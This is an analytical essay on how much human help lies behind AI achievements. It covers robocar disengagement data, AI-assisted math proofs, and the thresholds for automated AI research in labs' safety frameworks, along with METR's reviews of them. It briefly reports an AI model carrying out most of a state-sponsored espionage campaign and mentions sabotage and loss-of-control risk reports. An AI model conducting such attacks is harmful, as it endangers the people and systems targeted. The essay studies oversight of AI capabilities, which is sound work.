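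All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff help the vehicles, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility argued that such rates "aren't comparable" because companies have no standard way to measure them. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but it doesn't justify withholding how a company's own rate changes over time. Markey's original letter cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained, but perhaps few of the operator's interventions met California's definition of a disengagement.

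How much human help a driverless car needs also depends on what we want it to do. It may need no remote help to avoid a crash. The truck company Aurora says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will stop safely, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), but the stopped truck still hasn't delivered its load. Waymo also has a team that deals with collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, and other people clean and charge the cars. A trip with no driver and no remote session may still need several of these people before or afterwards.

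Remote help can also cause an error. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car can more easily reject a path that would hit a cyclist than wrong information it requested because its software was uncertain.

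### Trials of unmanned ground vehicles

Field trials of military robots have used similar measures for decades. Evaluators divide the total time or distance by the number of operator interventions, or report the share of the trial that the vehicle completed unaided.

In the early 2000s, the US Army tested its Demo III experimental vehicles over about 550 km, by day and night and in clear weather, rain and snow. The courses ran through desert, through woods and fields with dirt trails, and along narrow streets cluttered with parked cars, dumpsters and mannequins. James Albus, who later worked on the ALFUS framework, and colleagues reported that the vehicles operated without help for over 90% of both the time and the distance. The courses had no traffic, pedestrians or other moving objects.

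The share of distance covered with help doesn't determine how many times the operator intervened. Suppose the operator helped for exactly 10% of the route, or 55 km. That could mean 550 interventions of 100 metres each, one for every kilometre of the trial, or 55 interventions of a kilometre each, one every 10 km. The operator would have time for other work in the second case but would be tied to the vehicle in the first.

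The share is also a poor guide to ability. Cruise's cars went without assistance 96 to 98% of the time in 2023, not far above Demo III's 90%. But Cruise was carrying passengers through San Francisco traffic, while the Demo III vehicles encountered no moving cars in these tests.

### People who rarely have to intervene

A test driver who averaged 20 mph for 40 hours a week would go about 24 weeks between reportable disengagements at Waymo's 2025 average rate, and about a year and a half at Zoox's. Drivers also take over for reasons they don't have to report, but these are still long periods to stay ready for an emergency.

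*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which drew largely on industrial process control, described why people struggle to supervise automated systems. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Their manual skills fade with disuse, and the machine tends to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when those skills matter most. They also need to know what the process has been doing, and Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

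Later experiments broadly support this. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work but recovered worse from failures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Wickens later cited the trade-off between routine performance and failure recovery in defence of levels of automation. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. For a coding agent, that is roughly the step from explaining a bug to proposing the fix. The experiments were mostly simulations with planted failures, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real job.

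A low intervention count can come from a capable machine or an inattentive supervisor. Suppose car A makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 90% of them, while car B makes one every 500 miles and its driver catches only 40%. Car B's driver would catch 0.8 errors per 1,000 miles and car A's would catch 0.9, so car B would have fewer interventions despite making twice as many errors.

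| | Miles per intervention | Miles per missed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car A | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| Car B | 1,250 | 833 |

Car B looks slightly better on interventions, although it makes twice as many errors and its driver misses 12 times as many per mile. Collision and hard-braking reports would probably show that Car B is worse. This is a good argument for California's new list, and for reporting interventions by users of AI agents only alongside some measure of the mistakes the users missed.

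Remote assistance avoids some of the problem because the car requests help, so nobody has to watch for trouble. This works only in situations that the car flags as uncertain. The remote assistant also has not followed the last few minutes of the trip and has only seconds to understand the scene.

### What carries over to software agents

Some of California's record-keeping would work well for AI agents with little change. A log of who started each intervention and why would separate an agent's questions from a user's corrections, as Anthropic's study of Claude Code partly did. The 6,000-fold difference between Cruise's two figures shows why developers should count approvals, answers and emergency corrections separately. They should also count help from people the user never sees, such as support staff who restart stuck agents, because a log of the user's messages won't include it.

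The rate of disengagements per mile carries over less well to software tasks, because miles are more uniform than tasks. A mile on an empty road is much easier than one in central San Francisco, but regulators can sort miles by road type and speed limit, and a company that drives twice as many similar miles should expect about twice as many disengagements. Nobody has an equally good way to sort software tasks. The obvious candidate is how long a task takes a person, but that is a poor predictor of whether a model will solve a particular task.

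A takeover on the road also usually ends the problem. Once the driver has steered around an obstacle, it rarely affects the next mile. In software, a wrong assumption in the first hour can ruin the next ten hours of work, and nobody may notice until a customer complains. An agent that had one intervention in 100 tasks could still have left hidden defects in 20 of them. A parked car is also usually fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

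Software is easier in other ways. Most agents can wait an hour for an answer, so the person helping has time to read the history before replying. Testers can also save a copy of the files and conversation just before an intervention, then let the agent continue from that copy without the intervention. Waymo had to simulate other drivers to find out what would have happened without a takeover, but testers can find out by actually running the agent if it is doing a coding task in an isolated environment.

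## Reported achievements and the human help behind them

Testers could also rerun the most famous AI results of 2026 without the human help, but apparently nobody has. Until someone does, each result is best treated like a medical case report, a detailed account of one patient. It shows that something can happen, but not how often it happens or what caused it. To interpret a result, we need to know who chose the problem, who supplied the ideas, how often a person stepped in, and who selected it from all the attempts.

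### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

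Alpöge chose the problem long before Claude existed. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alpöge recalls planning as a student to attempt it decades later, and trying to learn every tool that might help. The longer extracts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe how the two shared the work. Alpöge had them combine two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided them to the right setting for a full proof. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

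One of Alpöge's examples shows what Claude contributed. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument about an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which you can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the new proof needed a substitute. Alpöge and Claude tried chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links. For numbers up to a million, that means 1,000 lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments.

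So Alpöge's known contributions came mostly early and set the direction, while Claude supplied some surprising ideas as well as the routine work. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a result about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, so one of the ideas that Alpöge combined may have come from another company's AI.

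People disagree about how much the proof depended on Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that it took months of extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge unusually good at "sculpting AI" but doesn't know how much of the success came from that skill and how much from better models and more computing power.

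Persiflage seems right to be uncertain. Alpöge's statement is good evidence that he guided the work, but it doesn't show whether Claude would have found the same route without him, perhaps after a much longer search. Anthropic could find out by giving the model only what mathematicians had published by 6 October and letting it work on its own. Anthropic would have to use the same model, because a newer one might have learned the proof in training.

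Participants' accounts also need some care. Alpöge's announcement said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated the figure as fact. Three days later Alpöge said it had been a joke and apologised for the confusion, as Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026) reports. The joke doesn't affect the proof, which a computer has checked, but participants' recollections of who thought of what can't be checked in a similar way.

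### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By contrast, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October and said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

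If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is remarkable for open problems, but it is far below the 50% that defines a time horizon. We couldn't convert it into a time horizon anyway, because there are no human completion times for problems that nobody had solved.

The 4,000 matters because a 9% success rate can look like 100% if a company publishes only its successes. A lab that tried 50 problems at this rate would have a 99% chance of solving at least one, and could then truthfully announce that its model had solved a famous problem from one prompt, even though the model would usually fail on a different problem.

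Counting the failures also raises the amount of computing used per result. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of this thinking for each problem with a result (4,000 × 3 / 372).

Somebody still had to choose the 4,000 problems and decide which answers were good enough to publish. A proof checker can do much of the judging, but only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the others, a person or another model had to judge the argument. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Selecting answers afterwards changes how able the model appears,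 but it doesn't count as steering because it doesn't change what the model does.

Google DeepMind reported this filtering in more detail earlier in the year, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Its researchers ran a model on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. Software discarded most of the answers and human experts judged the remainder, which left 13 resolved problems. For eight of these, the model had found an existing solution in the literature, so only five of the 700 had apparently new, autonomous solutions. Without the experts, a reader would have had trouble telling those five from the other answers, though models have improved a great deal since then.

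Outsiders can't yet repeat OpenAI's exercise with different prompts or an expert's hints, because the model is unreleased. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics (2026)*, an advisory group that had heard from more than 600 people asks AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI says it drew on the group's recommendations. It published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Ten summaries for 372 groups of results leave most of the work undocumented, but most announcements don't report how many problems were attempted.

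### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's result of 2 December probably falls between these two. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 factors as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in the 1980s how often each kind of class group should occur.

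Pagano was an unusually well-qualified guide because he and Peter Koymans had already proved a long-standing conjecture about a closely related question. "Guided" could mean that Pagano set the goal and told the agents when they were stuck, or that he supplied the main lemmas. The agents would have achieved much more in the first case, even if Pagano sent the same number of messages in both.

### Grading the autonomy of a proof

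*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposed giving each result a letter for autonomy and a number for novelty. H means mainly human work with minor help from AI, C means a collaboration with substantial contributions from both, and A means essentially autonomous work by the AI. Novelty runs from 0 (negligible) through 1 (minor), 2 (publishable research) and 3 (a major advance) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Separating the two scores helps because a company whose AI found an easy result autonomously and a hard one with an expert's help could otherwise let readers assume that the AI found the hard one autonomously.

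On the facts above, the grades would be roughly these:

| Result | Likely grade | What could change the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | C4 | Evidence that Claude had already proposed the approach Alpöge chose |
| OpenAI's single-prompt results | A, with a novelty score for each result | A prompt that contained the strategy for the proof |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | C3 | Evidence that Pagano gave encouragement and goals but no mathematics |

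The letter C covers collaborations that suggest very different things about what the AI could do alone. In one of DeepMind's own examples, the AI supplied the paper's overall strategy and the human authors worked out the rigorous details. With the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge supplied the early strategy and Claude did most of what followed. The letter A doesn't reflect how often a model succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 9% of problems gets the same letter for its successes as one that succeeds on 90%.

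A paper's byline also doesn't show how much of the work humans did. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs its papers "OpenAI", Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The same division of labour between humans and AI could therefore be credited to a company, a model or a group of people.

DeepMind's second proposal, a "human-AI interaction card", would help more. The card is a published record of the important prompts and the AI's replies, so readers can judge what the human and the AI each contributed. It would show whether Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann proof was a sentence or a month of detailed correction, and what Pagano told the agents in the Cohen–Lenstra work.

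Even a complete transcript leaves things out. Anthropic has published an annotated record of one agent's work on a mathematical result, with a list of what is missing. The record gives the length of each silent interval but not the model's private reasoning. Claude also wrote the annotations afterwards, so the commentary on who did what comes from a participant. A card for the Riemann proof would have a similar gap on the human side, because Alpöge prepared for years before the first prompt. A card also needs to mention abandoned sessions, or it will leave out an unknown number of exchanges that didn't work.

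### What percentages and counts leave out

Outside mathematics, companies often summarise human help as a percentage or a count. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The human share of the work depends on what you measure. If a mathematician's decisive suggestions take up 30 lines and the AI writes a 17-million-line proof, the human share is about 0.0002% of the lines. Alpöge admits that the Riemann code is full of junk, and a version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed, had only 76,000 lines. The same 30 lines would be about 0.04% of that version, a share more than 200 times as large, although the mathematician had done nothing extra. Measuring hours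 or actions has the same problem, because an agent that wastes effort raises its own share of the work.

Counts of human interventions fail in a different way, because they depend on whether a person or a program sends a message. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Claude had found a new result on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The person running the session mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. These messages contained no mathematics, and a short program could have sent them. If one had, they would have been part of the scaffold, and the number of interventions would have dropped to nearly zero.

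A single hint can help an agent far more than hundreds of generic prompts. Suppose a problem has 200 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and an agent needs a week to test each. Testing them in random order takes about 100 weeks on average. A mathematician who names the right approach cuts that to one week with one sentence, while someone who sends "keep going" every day for 100 weeks intervenes 700 times without narrowing the search.

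The hint's value also depends on how much computing is available. With 200 copies of the agent working at once, the search takes a week without any hint. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, searched on a much larger scale. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. A well-funded lab can sometimes run enough agents to do without an expert's hint, while a user with one agent can't. This works only if the right approach is among those the agents would try, and for the Riemann hypothesis we don't know whether it was.

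The ideas can also come from people who never sent the agents a message. Shepherd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether private sessions that he and Alpöge held with Codex informed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Counting OpenAI's own prompts couldn't show whether they did, because finding where an idea came from requires tracing the idea itself.

Failed attempts are usually the hardest part to find out about. The August result is a partial exception, because Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that 650 ideas failed and that Claude used 60 sub-agents. But those ideas failed within a run that succeeded. To estimate how often Claude would succeed at something similar, we would also need to know how many other problems people had given it without getting a result, and how much they had encouraged it.

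### A test that logged its interventions

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by choosing the task and deciding what to record before they know whether the system will succeed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others, introduces CRUX, a project based on this idea. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy task in the real world, and researchers study the logs of a few runs closely instead of scoring hundreds of runs automatically.

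For the first test, the agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Besides programming, it had to deal with accounts, forms and Apple's review process. It succeeded, and the evaluators logged one manual intervention that they considered avoidable.

This record is much more useful than a percentage because a reader can see what the person did and decide whether it mattered. But it covers only one run. Even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first attempt, so the result rules out very little about how reliable the agent is. Calling the help "avoidable" is also a prediction that the agent would have finished without it if the evaluators had set things up better. They could easily test this by fixing the set-up and running the same agent again without help.

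## What safety frameworks say about scaffolds and human help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Knowing how much help the model had in one project isn't enough to decide this. The frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for more protection or further review. The thresholds most closely related to autonomy concern AI research, because a company whose models speed up the building of better models could reach other dangerous abilities sooner.

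### Thresholds for automated AI research

The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its framework is still the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

| Company | Threshold, in short | What it describes |
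| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | A replacement for staff |
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research | A rate of progress |
| OpenAI (High) | Every researcher gains as much as from a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | An assistant to staff |
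| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist agent | A system working alone |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A replacement for staff |
| Google DeepMind | AI has sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | A rate of progress |

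OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

Human steering doesn't count against a system when the threshold is a rate of progress. If Anthropic's progress doubled because its staff had learned to direct thousands of agents well, that could meet Anthropic's threshold even if no model could finish a research project alone. A model can also reach OpenAI's High level while needing constant correction, as long as it helps researchers as much as the human assistant in that level's definition would.

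None of the thresholds on replacing people includes an intervention budget, although they seem to leave no room for human help. Human researchers ask their managers questions, and executives choose the company's goals. If models took over all the research jobs at Anthropic, someone would presumably still answer the models' questions and choose their goals. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how often the models could ask.

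OpenAI's Critical level has a similar gap. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from today's narrowly superhuman systems, and that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level.

Anthropic used to have a threshold much closer to a time horizon. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set it at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Entry-level researchers get plenty of advice, so a model that needed as much advice would arguably have crossed the threshold.

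The 2025 policy also had an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks autonomously. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be at the bottom of that range on METR's 2-hour figure and far past it on the 19-hour chat figure, so its standing against the checkpoint depends heavily on what "autonomously" means. Anthropic also didn't say what success rate the checkpoint requires. If Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falls as gradually with task length as GPT-5's, the model would pass about 67% of two-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

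### Why twice the progress needs much more than twice the productivity

Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its policy's example, computing normally grows threefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

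Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what this requires of the staff. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only with the square root of the speed-up in labour. In Anthropic's example, where computing and algorithms normally contribute the same amount, a labour speed-up of *L* makes overall progress faster by a factor of

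$$\frac{1+\sqrt{L}}{2}$$

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Speed-up in overall progress |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

So a company whose researchers get twice as much done is still far from doubling its progress. The equal weighting is a guess, though, and if labour had twice the weight of experiments, a speed-up of about 5 times would be enough. Cotra argues that a larger speed-up, perhaps 10 times, is now needed because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

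Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold clearly. Its February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that "progress" meant progress in the models' overall capabilities.

A July revision also clarified that a model can contribute a great deal to research without crossing Anthropic's threshold. Suppose progress would have halved without AI tools, perhaps because computing stopped growing as fast, but the tools keep it at its old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

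### What the frameworks require of elicitation

Anthropic's requirements for elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, have become less specific. The first version of its policy, in 2023, included figures such as spending 1% of computing on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with general requirements because, it said, specific methods go out of date. It also admitted at the time that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of having badly underestimated a model was low.

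The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding on this point than the companies' own frameworks. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets no common threshold for automated research and leaves signatories to define their own levels of risk.

| Framework | Scaffolds | Computing | Improvements after the test |
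| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Whatever a realistic attacker could use, plus further training and expert prompting | Enough to estimate what such an attacker could do | Informal forecasts up to the next round of tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| OpenAI | The best available | The most capable settings | Treats any test result as a lower bound |
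| Google DeepMind | Those likely to appear in systems built with the model | No amount given | Alert levels meant to give warning before the next tests |
| EU code | Those that misusers would have, and those in expected products | Adjusted to bring out the model's abilities | A safety margin |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic also had to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider retesting them after six months of accumulated improvements in prompts and scaffolds. The second requirement allowed for the possibility that a model's abilities could grow after training.

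But "a realistic attacker" is an odd standard for a threshold on automating research. The people most likely to speed up AI research with Claude are Anthropic's own staff, who have better scaffolds, more computing power and more practice than nearly any attacker. The EU code's second requirement, to match the setting in which people will use the model, fits this case better. Its examples, though, are scaffolding and tool access, so a company could probably comply by testing a chat model alone in its usual software. The code lists the level of human oversight among the sources of risk, but that is different from requiring a test in which a person helps the model.

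Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't include an elicitation method. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it commits to making "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and to publishing the evidence. The threshold on the rate of progress also makes elicitation less important, because the company's progress already reflects the scaffolds, computing and human skill that its staff use. But it can't reflect anything they haven't tried, such as a scaffold invented later.

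A company can also meet its legal obligations without a separate threshold for automated research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI, has tiers for the four risks that the EU code singles out: cyber offence, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, although the Preparedness Framework tracks it.

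### Asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague

By early 2026, Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model was below the entry-level researcher threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic asked the employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold.

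This question is hard to answer because the employee has to judge what the model can do now, guess what three months of work on the software would add, and decide how much supervision a "drop-in replacement" may have. Two people could agree about what Opus 4.6 can do and still give different answers if one imagines a colleague who gets a weekly meeting and the other imagines one who gets none.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of the survey and considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

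Even if 15 people had answered and all had said no, the share of similar employees who would say yes could be as high as 18% (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). A bigger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if most employees were wrong in the same direction.

METR also pointed out that the survey-based argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

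Anthropic itself acknowledged in February that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already raised this difficulty when it released Opus 4.5, and had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 explains that this avoids relying on "difficult and subjective assessments". Two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the entry-level threshold.

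Surveys about speed are still used. One Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model, reported that heavy users of Claude thought it had made them about twice as productive, with a mean above three times. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan doubts these figures because developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. The newer figure of 12 has the same weakness. Still, asking staff about their own working speed suits the current threshold better than asking them about a model three months from now, because they have some experience of their own speed.

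### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July, a week after the revised threshold took effect. It rates the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of all 186 pages, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating than before, partly because the best task-based tests had also reached their ceiling.

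With those tests used up, Anthropic relied more on how its own work was going. Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's production code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. The share of code is a poor guide to this speedup, because a project's pace can still depend on people even when Claude writes nearly all of the code.

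The report also revealed a stronger system called Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. Its results show how much depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports these scores on a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

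On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and didn't give it many general skills. If so, the index would understate how much Model 2 speeds up research. The threshold depends on progress in general capabilities, so the faster research would count toward it only later, through the models that Model 2 helps to build.

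Mowshowitz also no longer takes the thresholds literally. Mowshowitz would expect the company to reword a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hadn't. The July revision doesn't prove this suspicion, since Anthropic published its reasons and the change resolves a real ambiguity. Still, revising a threshold a week before the date the assessment covers makes the result harder for outsiders to trust.

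### METR's reviews before and after release

METR (2026) summarised its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. In another, it competed under tight limits to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

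A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment drew on performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the present speed-up to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

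These two kinds of assessment can disagree without either being wrong. Tests before release measure what a model does in an evaluator's set-up. The October assessment measures what Anthropic's researchers, models and computers achieve together, including the effect of every correction and good choice of problem. A model that is mediocre alone could speed up a skilled team considerably, and even a model that does well alone could add little if the team is waiting for experiments to finish.

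The October figure of "twice" is much less certain than it sounds. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had risen from at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models make the acceleration visible, because someone who sees only the public models could attribute it to a single jump with the Mythos models.

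METR also used its access to review the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." This presumably refers to the threshold on the rate of progress. Both judgements can be true because research can speed up a great deal before anyone has a model that could cause a catastrophe.

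### What Anthropic redacted

The public can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version, says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says they also cover the analysis of what might slow progress.

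The redactions probably removed the details most relevant to the question of human help, including why METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. METR's reasons might show whether models were completing whole projects or making skilled people faster. Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions affected them.

An unredacted review can still be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had nothing redacted from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they based it solely on the internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. OpenAI has had less outside scrutiny of self-improvement risk. A critic of the company notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card.

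Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated research threshold. Reviewers would see a nearly unredacted version but couldn't publish confidential details. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it didn't for the August report.

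### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues from METR's findings that the company has already met it. Progress is about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason.

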